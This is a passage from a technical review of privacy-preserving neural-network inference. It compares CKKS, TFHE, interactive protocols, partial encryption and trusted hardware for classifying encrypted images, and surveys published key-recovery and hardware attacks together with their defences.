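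ResNet-20 needs one bootstrap per activation layer, while ResNet-34 needs more than four and ResNet-50 about seven. Ebel and colleagues observe that the number of rotations follows the number of arithmetic operations more closely than the number of weights. The operation count can't be the whole explanation, since ResNet-50 has only 12% more operations than ResNet-34 but three times the rotations. ResNet-50's wider layers, with up to 2,048 channels, probably account for much of the difference. Orion splits a layer's matrix into blocks, one for each pair of input and output ciphertexts, so a layer with seven of each has up to 49 blocks.

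The same team also ran an object detector built on ResNet-34 at 448 by 448 pixels. The detector processed four times as many pixels as the classifier and took 17.5 hours, 4.4 times as long.

### Splitting one channel

A convolution combines neighbouring pixels, which may now be in different ciphertexts. For example, a channel of 4 by 4 pixels, numbered row by row from 1 to 16, needs two ciphertexts with eight slots each. The simplest split puts the first two rows in ciphertext A and the last two in B.

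To line up each pixel in A with the one below it, the server needs pixels 5 to 12, half of which are in B. It rotates both ciphertexts by four places:

- A becomes 5, 6, 7, 8, 1, 2, 3, 4.
- B becomes 13, 14, 15, 16, 9, 10, 11, 12.

It then keeps the first half of A and the second half of B, and adds them. The masks can be part of the filter weights, so they use no extra level. Maloney, Obrecht and colleagues (2023) call these pieces *channel shards* in *High-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks on Homomorphically Encrypted Data via Sharding Ciphertexts*. When a whole channel fits into a ciphertext, they distribute complete channels instead, so no pixel is separated from its neighbours.

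Ling and colleagues use *interleaved packing*, which separates neighbours on purpose. With four slots per ciphertext, the same channel becomes:

| Ciphertext | Pixels |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 3, 9, 11 |
| Q | 2, 4, 10, 12 |
| R | 5, 7, 13, 15 |
| S | 6, 8, 14, 16 |

Q contains the right-hand neighbours of all the pixels in P, in the right order, so the server doesn't have to rotate anything. The pixels below P are in R, and the diagonal ones are in S. For a full 3 by 3 filter, each ciphertext needs three rotated versions instead of eight. A convolution with stride 2 is even simpler because the server computes only the output for P, and the smaller image then sits in one ciphertext without gaps.

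A designer could also cut the image into overlapping strips and process each one separately. Ling and colleagues object that the overlap has to grow with every convolution, so deeper networks waste more slots.

### What higher resolution buys

Maloney and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on images of 128 by 128 and 256 by 256 pixels, using a server with a 64-core processor. The smaller images needed up to 32 ciphertexts at once, and the larger ones needed up to 128.

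| | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.1% | 80.2% |
| Convolutions | 1,483 s | 5,891 s |
| Bootstrapping | 2,409 s | 4,924 s |
| Activations | 341 s | 611 s |
| Pooling and final layer | 220 s | 1,583 s |
| Total | 4,453 s | 13,009 s |

With four times as many pixels, the run took 2.9 times as long. Convolution time quadrupled while bootstrapping time only doubled, so convolutions became the largest part of the running time. The customer gains 6.1 points of accuracy but waits almost two and a half hours longer. A service could therefore offer lower resolution to save time, much as it could offer a smaller network.

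### The cost of residual connections

Baruch, Drucker and colleagues (2023), in *Training Large Scale Polynomial CNNs for E2E Inference over Homomorphic Encryption*, ran a ResNet-50 at 224 by 224 pixels in 2.53 hours on 32 threads. Orion took nine hours, but the 2.53-hour run amounts to 81 thread-hours if all the threads were busy. Their network used 8,480 bootstraps, compared with 351 for Orion's. Their ciphertexts had half the usual number of slots, which explains at most a factor of two of that difference.

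Residual connections cause some of these bootstraps, because the outputs of both paths through a block must be at the same level before they can be added. In HElayers, the software that Baruch and colleagues used, the outputs must also be packed the same way, so the server sometimes has to convert one of them. In ResNet-50, these conversions took 11% of the time and bootstrapping took 26%.

Baruch and colleagues removed the skip connections during training by multiplying them by a factor that falls gradually from 1 to 0. How much this saves depends on the degree of the polynomial activation.

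| Degree | Bootstraps with connections | Without | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,328 | 896 | 2.53× |
| 8 | 5,136 | 3,968 | 1.37× |
| 18 | 8,480 | 6,976 | 1.21× |

With a deep activation, the server has to bootstrap often anyway, so matching the two routes adds relatively little.

The team did not measure accuracy for the 2.53-fold speedup, because they trained networks without residual connections only at degree 18. Those tests used CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. When networks were trained from scratch, removing the connections lowered accuracy by half a point. But the network that kept them could start from pretrained weights and reached 99.5%, compared with 93.58% for the one without. That difference of about six points is a large loss of accuracy for a 1.21-fold speedup.

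Changing the architecture worked better. ConvNeXt, a modern relative of ResNet, has one activation per block instead of three. With activations of degree 4, a small ConvNeXt needed 1,360 bootstraps and still classified 97.03% of the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

### Sending frequencies instead of pixels

TFHE, a scheme that works on small integers, can look up ReLU in a table instead of approximating it with a polynomial. But it has no slots, so the server has to process each value separately. For an ImageNet-size image, ResNet-18 applies ReLU to 2.31 million values and needs 22.4 million bootstraps, each far smaller than one in CKKS.

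*DCT-CryptoNets* (Roy and Roy, 2025) reduces that number by changing the input. Before encryption, the phone applies the *discrete cosine transform* used in JPEG files, which turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 coefficients per colour component, ranging from average brightness to the finest detail. It keeps 64 of each block's 192 coefficients, mainly coarse ones, and arranges them as 64 maps of 56 by 56 values. The network can then skip its first shrinking steps and its first ReLU, which leaves 1.51 million ReLUs and 15.6 million bootstraps.

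On 96 threads, classifying one photograph from its frequencies took 8,562 seconds (2.4 hours), compared with 16,115 seconds for the same kind of network using ordinary pixels. Accuracy was 66.3% with frequencies and 66.1% with pixels. Keeping only six coefficients lowered accuracy to 55.5%.

Two teams ran ResNet-50 on large images under CKKS in 2023, before Roy and Roy argued that CKKS has difficulty with networks of this size because its approximation errors accumulate. Their argument also conflicts with the finding by Maloney and colleagues that the average error in a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.0002 from layer to layer.

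### GPUs, and a missing VGG

In 2023, the GPU version of *HyPHEN* ran ResNet-18 on one ImageNet-sized photograph in 14.7 seconds, about ten times as long as its ResNet-20 takes on a CIFAR image. *HyPHEN* reported no ImageNet accuracy, but Baruch and colleagues reported accuracies for large images. Using an Nvidia A100 GPU and a CPU, they ran ResNet-18 in 7.4 minutes, ResNet-50 in 31 minutes and ResNet-152 in 76 minutes. The GPU computed only the bootstraps and activations because the remaining layers needed more than its 80 gigabytes of memory.

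A newer GPU method improves the packing. Ran, Gong and colleagues (2026) point out in *FEnc²* that Orion saves rotations by putting many channels into one ciphertext, but this stops working once a single channel fills a ciphertext. Their method cuts the feature maps into blocks and places neighbouring pixels in separate ciphertexts, as interleaved packing does. It also merges ciphertexts that have become partly empty. For ResNet-18, it fills all the slots, compared with 50% for Orion's packing, and uses 58% fewer rotations for a single image.

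With 16 images per batch on an RTX A6000, the amortized latency is 240 seconds per image. A customer would wait 64 minutes for the whole batch, longer than the 7.4 minutes that Baruch and colleagues needed for one image, although the A6000 is a smaller card than theirs. On batches of four, Ran and colleagues found their method 8.9 times as fast as Orion's packing on the same GPU.

None of these teams ran a VGG at ImageNet size. *CryptDough* (2026) uses VGG-16 on X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, but with secure multiparty computation, in which several computers work together on data that none of them can read alone. VGG-16 would be hard to run under CKKS because its layers are so large. At this image size, the first convolution outputs 3,211,264 values, enough to fill 98 ciphertexts. At nine seconds per bootstrap on one core, refreshing them all once would take about 15 minutes. *CryptoUNets*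 (2025) applies homomorphic encryption to medical images, but its network outlines structures in the images instead of classifying them.

### How much accuracy survives?

Ebel and colleagues took pretrained ResNets, replaced ReLU with SiLU and max pooling with average pooling, and fine-tuned them. They report that the resulting accuracies, 73.66% for ResNet-34 and 76.22% for ResNet-50, match those of the original ReLU networks. On CIFAR-10, where they did not mention starting from pretrained weights, SiLU had lowered accuracy by 2.1 points on average.

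Whether the encrypted ResNet-50 loses accuracy depends on the baseline. Baruch and colleagues started from a ReLU version with 80.86% accuracy and ended at 76.20% with polynomials of degree 18, a loss of 4.7 points. The other team's encrypted design is equally accurate, but that team reports no loss because its baseline was lower. Maloney and colleagues reached 80.2% at slightly higher resolution, which suggests that most of the 4.7 points can be recovered.

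Their network uses GELU, another smooth function similar to ReLU, approximated by a polynomial of degree 59 that takes six levels. During training, they added penalties that push the inputs of each activation towards a normal distribution, which keeps extreme values rare. GELU's smoothness helps mainly when the input range is narrow. For inputs between −16 and 16, the best polynomial of degree 59 fits GELU 389 times as closely as the best one for ReLU fits ReLU. Between −65 and 65, it fits only 1.2 times as closely.

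Simpler polynomials lose more accuracy. Peregrine's quartic lowers ResNet-18 from 69.8% to 67.8%, and the quadratic ResNet-18 of Ran and colleagues reaches 66.8%. The quadratic result is still progress, since Baruch and colleagues note that *HyPHEN* had not managed to train a ResNet-18 on ImageNet by 2023. The precise ReLU chain may not be a reliable alternative at this size, because Baruch and colleagues could not reproduce its published ImageNet results for ResNet-50, even without encryption.

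All these accuracies are for unencrypted networks. Running Orion's ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images under encryption would take one thread 51 years. Each team encrypted far fewer images.

| Network | Team | Hardware | Latency | Accuracy, unencrypted | Encrypted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Roy and Roy | 96 threads | 2.4 h | 66.3% | Accuracy effects simulated |
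| ResNet-18 | Ran and colleagues | RTX A6000 | 64 min for 16 | 66.8% | Not stated |
| ResNet-34 | Ebel and colleagues | 1 thread | 3.98 h | 73.66% | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | Ebel and colleagues | 1 thread | 8.98 h | 76.22% | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | Baruch and colleagues | 32 threads | 2.53 h | 76.20% | 10 |
| ResNet-50 | Baruch and colleagues | A100 and CPU | 31 min | 76.20% | 500 |
| ResNet-50, 256 × 256 | Maloney and colleagues | 64 cores | 3.6 h | 80.2% | 25 |

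Peregrine's ResNet-18 is not in the table because Ling and colleagues report no encrypted run for it. Their encrypted run of MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, took 3.1 hours on one thread at 256 by 256 pixels.

A few encrypted images are enough to check the arithmetic. Orion's scores for its two ImageNet pictures differed from the unencrypted ones by 0.002 to 0.003 on average, and the differences in Maloney and colleagues' ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.001. Errors that small rarely change a label. But a few images are too few to measure how often an unusual photograph pushes a value outside the range where a polynomial approximation is accurate and ruins the result. Even 500 runs without such a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%.

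Ebel and colleagues encrypted 100 test images per network from TinyImageNet, whose photographs are 64 by 64 pixels. ResNet-18 scored 57% on the encrypted images, compared with 60.57% unencrypted, and MobileNet scored 62%, compared with 56.31%. The standard error is about five points, so neither difference shows whether encryption affects accuracy.

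## Do other ways of hiding the image offer better terms?

CKKS is slow because it cannot compute ReLU directly and because the server has to run every layer on ciphertexts. Four other approaches remove one or both of these obstacles, but they have other drawbacks for the customer, such as lower accuracy, more data traffic or a greater need for trust.

| Approach | How it computes ReLU | Messages per image | Whom the customer trusts with the picture |
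|---|---|---|---|
| CKKS | Polynomial | One each way | Nobody |
| TFHE | Lookup table for small whole numbers | One each way | Nobody |
| Interactive protocol | Exactly, with help from the customer's device | At least one exchange per ReLU layer | Nobody, or several servers that must not pool their data |
| Partial encryption | Exactly in the unencrypted layers | One each way | Whoever runs the unencrypted layers, which may be the customer |
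| Trusted hardware | Exactly | One each way | The chip maker |

### A table instead of a polynomial

TFHE encrypts each number separately. A ciphertext consists of a list of random numbers a and one further number

b = a·s + (q/P)·m + e (mod q),

where s is the secret key, m is one of P whole numbers and e is a small error. As long as e stays below q/(2P), rounding removes it and the phone recovers m exactly.

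The server can quickly add such ciphertexts or multiply them by small whole-number weights. For ReLU, it uses a *programmable bootstrap*, which writes the function's values into the coefficients of a polynomial, shifts them by an amount that depends on the encrypted input, and takes the coefficient that ends up first. For inputs from −4 to 3, the table for ReLU is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The bootstrap also refreshes the ciphertext, so the network can have any number of layers.

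Each extra bit of input doubles the size of the table. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, gives 489 milliseconds for one lookup with an 8-bit input. ResNet-20 applies ReLU to 188,416 values per CIFAR photograph, so the lookups would take almost 26 hours if the server did them one at a time. Designers who use TFHE therefore *quantize* their networks, rounding weights and intermediate values to a few bits. By comparison, a CKKS bootstrap on one core refreshes 32,768 values in about nine seconds, or 0.3 milliseconds per value.

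### REDsec and an uneven comparison

*REDsec* (Folkerts, Gouert and Tsoutsos, 2023) restricts the weights to −1, 0 and 1. Multiplying a value by one of these weights negates it, drops it or keeps it unchanged. The server adds the results as integers, and the activation keeps only the sign of the sum, a single bit.

REDsec's larger network classifies 88.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and takes 4,622 seconds per image, using all 96 threads of the machine. AutoFHE's fastest ResNet-20 classifies 91.96% correctly and takes 45 seconds per image, but this is an amortized latency, the time for a batch divided by the number of images in it. A customer would have waited 77 minutes for REDsec's single image and 72 minutes for AutoFHE's batch. Ao and Boddeti's conclusion that AutoFHE is 103 times as fast therefore applies to the number of images the same machine can process in a given time. For a single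 image, AutoFHE is probably closer to four times as fast, since its network took 1,173 seconds when Chielle and colleagues ran it on another server.

Ao and Boddeti blame the lower accuracy on REDsec's three-valued weights, but the one-bit activations may do more harm. Folkerts and colleagues list published ImageNet results in which AlexNet scores 57.1% at full precision and 56.8% with binary weights. When the activations are binary too, one version scores only 36.3%.

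### Faster lookups on GPUs

Ku, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Encrypted Neural Networks*, keep more precision in the steps where it adds little time. Their design, FHE-Neuron, adds up weighted inputs as 16-bit numbers and reduces the precision only just before the lookup. The lookup then distinguishes 4,096 positions instead of 65,536, so it rounds each sum to a multiple of 16 and adds some noise. The team fine-tunes the network's weights with simulated noise of the same size.

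A nine-layer VGG scored 90.5% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under encryption, compared with 91.5% unencrypted. Without fine-tuning, it scored 85.8%. The time per image depends heavily on the hardware.

| Hardware | VGG-9, one image |
|---|---|
| One RTX 3090 | 765 s |
| One RTX 4090 | 325 s |
| One H100 | 146 s |
| Seven H100s | 30 s |

Even the single RTX 3090 is faster than REDsec, which took 1,769 seconds on eight older T4 GPUs. Ku and colleagues call their speed comparable to CKKS, but they compare it with a CKKS system that took 53 seconds. That is a weak benchmark, since *HyPHEN*'s GPU version ran a more accurate ResNet-20 in 1.4 seconds.

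They also stress that FHE-Neuron needs less than 20 gigabytes of memory, while several CKKS systems need well over 100. But a CKKS system can use as little memory as this TFHE one. *Activate Me!* cites a ResNet-20 by Rovida and Leporati that runs under CKKS and uses 15.1 gigabytes.

Larger networks still take hours. In *Estimating the Latencies of Encrypted Neural Network Inference*, a discussion on the forum of Zama, a TFHE software company, users quote 2 hours and 12 minutes per image for a ResNet-18 with 7-bit values on a 192-core machine. The network needs 6.17 million lookups of roughly 0.3 seconds each, which would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes if spread evenly over the 192 cores, so lookups can account for the whole running time. In one reply, a user reports that up to 1% of the lookups can fail without reducing the accuracy of ResNet and VGG models, which lets the owner choose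 faster settings.

Errors matter in some cases. When Roy and Roy reduced the number of lookups in their ImageNet network by sending frequencies instead of pixels, the uncertainty in its encrypted accuracy fell from 2.5 percentage points to 1.

### Switching schemes for ReLU

A server could use CKKS for the convolutions and a lookup scheme for ReLU alone. *Activate Me!* tests this with the following steps:

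1. The server converts the CKKS ciphertext into separate TFHE-style ciphertexts, one for each value.
2. It compares each value with zero.
3. It converts the results back into one CKKS ciphertext, which holds 1 for every positive value and 0 for every negative one.
4. It multiplies this mask by the original ciphertext.

The ReLU then uses only one CKKS level. In ResNet-20, the number of bootstraps fell from 18 to eight, but the time for one image rose from 1,145 to 1,697 seconds. The comparisons and conversions took longer than the ten bootstraps they replaced. In LeNet-5, a small network for handwritten digits, switching removed all four bootstraps, but the run took 1.7 times as long.

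Accuracy was 89.8% with switching and 83.8% with a polynomial, against about 92.2% for the unencrypted network. The test used 250 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. More importantly, the polynomial version is unusually inaccurate. Ke and colleagues lost only 0.2 points with a polynomial of degree 59. FHEON, from the same research group as *Activate Me!*, used polynomials and reached 92.2% in 403 seconds on a similar 12-core processor, making it more accurate and faster than the switching method.

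### Computing ReLU together with the customer

In interactive protocols, the customer's device does part of the computation. Gazelle (2018) uses homomorphic encryption for the linear layers and a *garbled circuit* for each ReLU. One party creates the garbled circuit by encrypting the truth table of every gate in a small logic circuit. The other party can then evaluate the circuit without learning the values inside it.

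Suppose a convolution gives −3 for some pixel. The server holds this result only in encrypted form. It adds a random number, say 10, and sends the ciphertext to the phone, which decrypts it and gets 7. Since only the server has the 10 and only the phone has the 7, neither can recover the −3 alone. The garbled circuit subtracts 10 from 7, applies ReLU and masks the result, 0, with a new random number. The phone then encrypts its share of the result for the next layer.

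This gives an exact ReLU, and max pooling works the same way. The server never has to bootstrap, because it receives fresh ciphertexts at every layer. Gazelle was 20 to 30 times as fast as earlier protocols, according to Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *PRICE*.

Delphi, from 2020, saves some of the garbled circuits by replacing part of the ReLUs with x². Before the picture arrives, the two parties prepare a random number a and its square, each split into two shares. During the run, they reveal only the difference d = x − a, and then use

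x² = d² + 2da + a².

If x is 5 and a is 3, then d is 2 and the sum is 4 + 12 + 9 = 25. Each party can compute its share of the answer without further messages, because d is known and the rest is only a weighted sum of the shares. Ao and Boddeti note that accuracy falls significantly when such protocols replace most of their ReLUs this way.

The main drawback is communication. ResNet-20 has 19 ReLU layers, so the phone and the server must exchange data at least 19 times, which adds about a second at 50 milliseconds per round trip. The volume of data is a bigger problem. If a garbled circuit takes up two kilobytes per value, the network's 188,416 values require 377 megabytes for one small photograph. The phone also has to stay online and keep computing, whereas with purely homomorphic encryption it sends one request and waits. For this reason, Folkerts and colleagues consider the two approaches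 too different to compare directly. Ao and Boddeti accept that homomorphic encryption may be slower and use more memory.

Researchers were still developing interactive protocols in 2025 and 2026, but these still depended on the network connection. *Pacifo* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes EPCNN, a 2025 protocol in which the client determines the signs of disguised convolution results. Other designs split the image between two or three servers, so the client can go offline. The servers can then communicate over a fast connection, but the client has to trust that their operators won't combine what they hold. A company that wants to offer a service on its own may find it harder to find an independent second operator than to buy a faster GPU.

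### Letting the phone run the first layers

Li and colleagues built Pacifo, a system that encrypts only the final layers of a ResNet-20. They start with a network trained on CIFAR-100 and treat its weights as public. They freeze the first six or eight of its nine residual blocks and train the remaining layers on CIFAR-10 with guidance from a teacher network.

The phone runs the frozen layers unencrypted, with ordinary ReLUs. It then encrypts their output, which fits into a single ciphertext, and sends it to the server. The server runs the private layers with the quadratic 0.495x² + 0.5x + 0.0656 in place of ReLU. The phone and server exchange 10.5 to 11.5 megabytes in total per image.

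Li and colleagues compare this with Rovida and Leporati's fully encrypted network, using eight threads of the same processor model.

| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Layers under encryption | Private weights | Latency | Accuracy, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rovida and Leporati | 20 | 278,300 | 426.5 s | 91.67% |
| Pacifo, six blocks on the phone | 7 | 206,300 | 135.1 s | 92.58% |
| Pacifo, eight blocks on the phone | 3 | 74,600 | 16.9 s | 88.19% |

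The faster version is 4.4 points less accurate than the slower one. The same partly frozen network scores 88.11% with ReLU, so the quadratic activation isn't the cause. Accuracy probably drops because the frozen layers learned their features from CIFAR-100 and cannot adapt to the new task. A company with unusual images, such as medical scans, might lose more accuracy.

Running fewer layers on ciphertexts also makes stronger security feasible. The version that runs six blocks on the phone takes 150 seconds at 192-bit security and 257 seconds at 256-bit security.

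Pacifo suits a company that has adapted a public model and wants to keep its changes secret. If the company were willing to hand over the last 74,600 weights as well, the phone could classify the picture itself in milliseconds. A company with a GPU has less reason to accept the loss of accuracy, since *HyPHEN*'s GPU version is faster even though it encrypts the whole network.

### When only the last step is encrypted

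Two other systems from 2026 report times well below a second, but they leave almost the entire network unencrypted.

*AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses Vision Transformers, a newer family of image classifiers that cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. The transformer runs on the unencrypted picture and condenses it into one summary vector, and only this vector is encrypted for the final classification step. The reported time for a mid-sized transformer on CIFAR-10 is 10.5 milliseconds, almost all of it spent on encryption and decryption. This figure excludes the time needed to run the transformer.

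The team also lists 0.67 seconds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. This can't be the time for a fully encrypted network, because the encryption settings allow only two or three successive multiplications and the software has no bootstrapping. PAPER needed 18 levels for a ResNet-18, even after removing every level it could.

PRICE places a trusted computer, such as a hospital's own gateway, between the phone and the cloud. This *edge* computer runs the unencrypted photograph through every layer of the network except the last, then encrypts the resulting 512 or 768 numbers. The cloud multiplies the encrypted numbers by the final layer's weights and returns encrypted scores.

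| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | ImageNet, Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Total latency | 57 ms | 185 ms |
| Of which cloud | 18–19 ms | 74 ms |
| Accuracy, encrypted | 96.64% | 85.99% |

Encryption did not change accuracy in any of these tests, as one would expect with a single linear layer. For comparison, Nguyen and colleagues cite NeuJeans, a system that encrypts an entire ResNet-50. It took 56 seconds per ImageNet image and correctly classified 74.1% of 3,000 encrypted validation images.

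The CIFAR-10 classifier in the cloud has only 5,120 weights and ten constant offsets. The edge computer has already done nearly all the work and could finish it faster than it can encrypt the input. Encryption is useful here only if the cloud's owner wants to keep the weights secret, and they are easy to recover because the scores are linear in the 512 inputs. Anyone who sees the inputs and scores can solve for all the weights after 513 suitable queries. Nguyen and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 model on the edge computer itself, so the weights were not secret from it in their test.

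### Trusting a chip

*Confidential computing* protects the image with hardware. The processor sets aside an area, called a *trusted execution environment*, that the server's operating system can't read, and encrypts its contents whenever they leave the chip for main memory. Intel SGX is one example.

Before sending the photograph, the phone requests an *attestation*, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the program running in its protected area. If it is the right program, the phone sends the photograph with ordinary encryption. The network then runs on unencrypted numbers inside the chip, with its original ReLUs and full accuracy. The slowdown is usually measured in percent, whereas homomorphic encryption slows the network by a factor of thousands. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this protection for PRICE when the edge computer itself isn't trustworthy. They expect attestation,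 loading the model and moving data in and out of the protected area to add time, but did not measure how much.

In return, the customer has to trust the chip's design and the secrecy of its signing keys. The company that runs the server is well placed to attack both because it has physical access to the machine. In 2025, academic researchers published *Battering RAM* and *TEE.fail*, two attacks that use an inexpensive device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* extracted attestation keys from a fully updated Intel server. An operator with such a key could make an unprotected machine appear protected to the customer's phone. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such physical attacks. The attacks do not affect homomorphic encryption, because the server never holds a key that could decrypt the picture.

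## What does the encryption protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Unlike trusted hardware, homomorphic encryption relies on a mathematical problem for its security. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, a server that follows the protocol learns nothing about the photograph, the values inside the network or the final scores. The guarantee does not cover a server that departs from the protocol, a customer who tries to copy the model, or results that leave the phone after decryption.

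### The problem behind the guarantee

The problem is called *ring learning with errors*. Someone picks a secret polynomial s with small coefficients and publishes pairs (a, a·s + e), where each a is random and each e is a small random error. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs of completely random polynomials. Anyone could find s from a single pair by division if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method with the errors included when the parameters are suitable.

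A CKKS ciphertext is a ring-LWE pair with a message added. If nobody without the secret key can tell these pairs from random ones, then nobody without it can tell the ciphertext of one photograph from that of another. The server computes every later value from ciphertexts and keys it already holds, so running the network gives it no further information. It still sees who sends pictures, when, and how many.

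The evaluation keys contain information about the secret key, encrypted under that same key, so using them requires a second assumption, that this is safe. Cryptographers call this assumption *circular security*, and Köstler and Guimarães note that every scheme with bootstrapping makes it.

No one has proved either assumption, so designers estimate how much work the best known attack would take. Köstler and Guimarães accept a set of parameters if the best known attack on a conventional computer needs at least 2^128 basic operations. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second would need about ten trillion years to complete that many. A better attack would lower the estimate, and the designer would then need a smaller modulus or a larger ring degree.

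### Why a sparse key needs its own check

In an ordinary secret key, each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so about two thirds are nonzero. A *sparse* key may have only 32 or 64 nonzero coefficients among thousands. This reduces the computation needed for bootstrapping, because the unknown multiple of q₀ that a bootstrap removes comes from fewer ciphertext coefficients.

Sparse keys also have fewer possible values, so an attacker can combine guessing with the usual mathematical methods. A larger modulus makes the errors relatively smaller and the problem easier to solve, so sparse keys need a much smaller modulus for the same security. Köstler and Guimarães computed the largest modulus that still gives 128-bit security for sparse keys with exactly one nonzero coefficient in each block.

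| Ring degree | Ordinary key | 64 nonzero coefficients | 32 nonzero coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 214 bits | 102 bits | 27 bits |
| 16,384 | 430 bits | 209 bits | 59 bits |

A deep network cannot run with such a small modulus. The usual solution is two keys. The image and all the network's values stay encrypted under the ordinary key, and the server switches to the sparse key only at the lowest level, where the modulus is a single prime.

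The 2025 paper on SHIP, a parallel bootstrapping method, checked one of its sparse keys at a modulus of 55 bits. The comparable limit in the table is 27 bits, so Köstler and Guimarães used a different kind of switching key that keeps the modulus at 25 bits. They also found that earlier papers had underestimated the work required for some guessing attacks by at least 25 bits. A label of "128-bit security" therefore depends on which attacks the designers considered and how they estimated the work required.

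### When decrypted results leave the phone

Even with sound parameters, CKKS can lose its key if someone else sees decrypted results. Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, discovered this weakness. CKKS decryption leaves the error in its result:

b + a·s = m + e (mod Q).

The server has a and b. If it also gets the decrypted value, it has the whole right-hand side, and the error no longer hides s. For example, with single numbers instead of polynomials, suppose Q is 101, a is 17, b is 58 and the decrypted value is 42. Then 58 + 17s = 42 (mod 101), whose only solution is s = 5. A real key has thousands of coefficients, but the equations are still linear.

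Li and Micciancio tested the attack on five open-source libraries and recovered keys within seconds. They computed means, variances and approximations of the logistic and exponential functions, but did not test image classifiers. The attack works even if the attacker only observes and everyone else follows the protocol. In one of their examples, several hospitals encrypt patient records with a shared key, and an investigator receives decrypted statistics. Those statistics could expose the key, and therefore every record.

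This attack is a danger if an app reports the decrypted scores to the company, perhaps to monitor quality, or publishes them. A customer who reads the label on the phone and sends nothing back is not exposed to it. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* says the weakness matters for "some special practical applications". *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) also examines which applications the attack affects and how different libraries responded.

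Checri, Sirdey and colleagues, in *On the practical CPAD security of "exact" and threshold FHE schemes*, found a related key-recovery attack that extends to TFHE, BFV and BGV in their basic forms, even though these exact schemes round the error away.

### Hiding the error under more noise

The standard remedy is to add fresh random noise, much larger than the error it hides, to each decrypted result before sharing it. In *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022) proved that this works and that much less noise would leave CKKS open to attack. They calculated that 128-bit security requires about 75 bits of noise. This falls to about 45 bits if the designer accepts 64-bit security for the part of the proof that holds however much computing power an attacker has.

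A requirement of 45 bits means adding noise about 2^45 times as large as the error. If a network's scores have an error of 0.0001, the noise would be around 3.5 billion, making the scores useless. To release usable scores, the server would have to compute them with about 45 more bits of precision. With the common 40-bit primes, that would more than double the size of each level and leave room for fewer than half as many levels.

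The number of released results matters too. Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*, used a proof-checking program to verify that the noise raises an attacker's chance of success by at most

√(qn) / 2γ,

where q is the number of results, n is the number of coefficients and γ is the ratio of the noise to the largest possible error. With 65,536 coefficients, one result and a limit of 2^-40, γ has to be 2^47. For a million results it has to be about 2^57. A simpler proof would multiply γ by a million instead of a thousand and lose ten more bits of precision. The verified theorem assumes that the error never exceeds its bound, and Lee and colleagues do not claim to have verified a real CKKS system.

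The noise must match the worst error that the computation could produce. Li, Micciancio and colleagues showed that basing it on the actual error in each ciphertext is insecure. According to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), later attacks also defeated this protection when the user chose parameters for one computation and then ran another. The OpenFHE library can add the noise, but its default CKKS mode does not. Köstler and Guimarães do not aim to protect against this kind of attack, and they say the bootstrapping methods they compare with don't either.

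### A server that learns from rejected results

A dishonest server may be able to learn about the key without seeing any scores. In a *reaction attack*, it sends the phone specially made ciphertexts instead of real results and watches how the app responds. What it learns about the key depends on whether the app accepts the result or instead reports an error or asks again.

Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026) showed in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* that one such bit per ciphertext is enough to recover the key. For the attack to work, the server needs evaluation keys of a kind that bootstrapping normally requires. The attack recovered the full key in every test without solving ring learning with errors. At a ring degree of 65,536, it took about 109,000 responses for an ordinary key and 1,801 for a sparse key with 128 nonzero coefficients.

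In the two-key arrangement, the phone decrypts with the ordinary key, so the larger number applies. A customer who sent one picture a minute would take 76 days to give the server that many responses. An automated system, such as a hospital's, could reach that number much sooner. Filtering out similar ciphertexts does not help, because the server can randomize each one. The customer can change keys regularly, which means uploading gigabytes of new evaluation keys each time, or keep the server from seeing whether the app accepted a result.

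### Proving that the server ran the right network

A dishonest server operator could also save money by running a faster, less accurate model. AutoFHE's fastest VGG-11, for instance, takes less than a quarter as long as its ResNet-32 with eight bootstraps but is 6.4 percentage points less accurate.

The customer can run a simple check by mixing in test pictures whose labels they know. The server cannot recognize them because it cannot read any picture. But on 100 test pictures, the better network would get about 93 right and the worse one about 87, with a standard error of around three each. The customer would need several hundred to be confident which network the server used, and each takes as long to classify as a real picture. The customer also won't be able to use test pictures to detect a server that falsifies only a few answers.

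The server can send a short cryptographic proof with every answer, which lets the customer check the computation without repeating it. Such proofs are difficult to make for CKKS because most proof systems work with numbers modulo one large prime, while CKKS works with long polynomials modulo a product of primes. CKKS also rounds after multiplications, so the server has to prove that every remainder it dropped was small enough, which takes a *range proof* over thousands of coefficients.

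*Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) measured the main overheads on three small networks. Each has 30 inputs, two fully connected hidden layers with squaring as the activation function, and two outputs. The networks classify 4,096 samples at once and use 48 to 192 ciphertext multiplications.

- The range proofs took from 1 minute 24 seconds to 5 minutes 54 seconds on one thread. The team's previous method would have needed at least 80 minutes on up to 48 threads for the largest network.
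- The part of the proof that covers the network's wiring takes up about 170 megabytes.
- The customer can check individual components in 0.2 to 1.8 seconds, but the team has not yet built the complete verifier.

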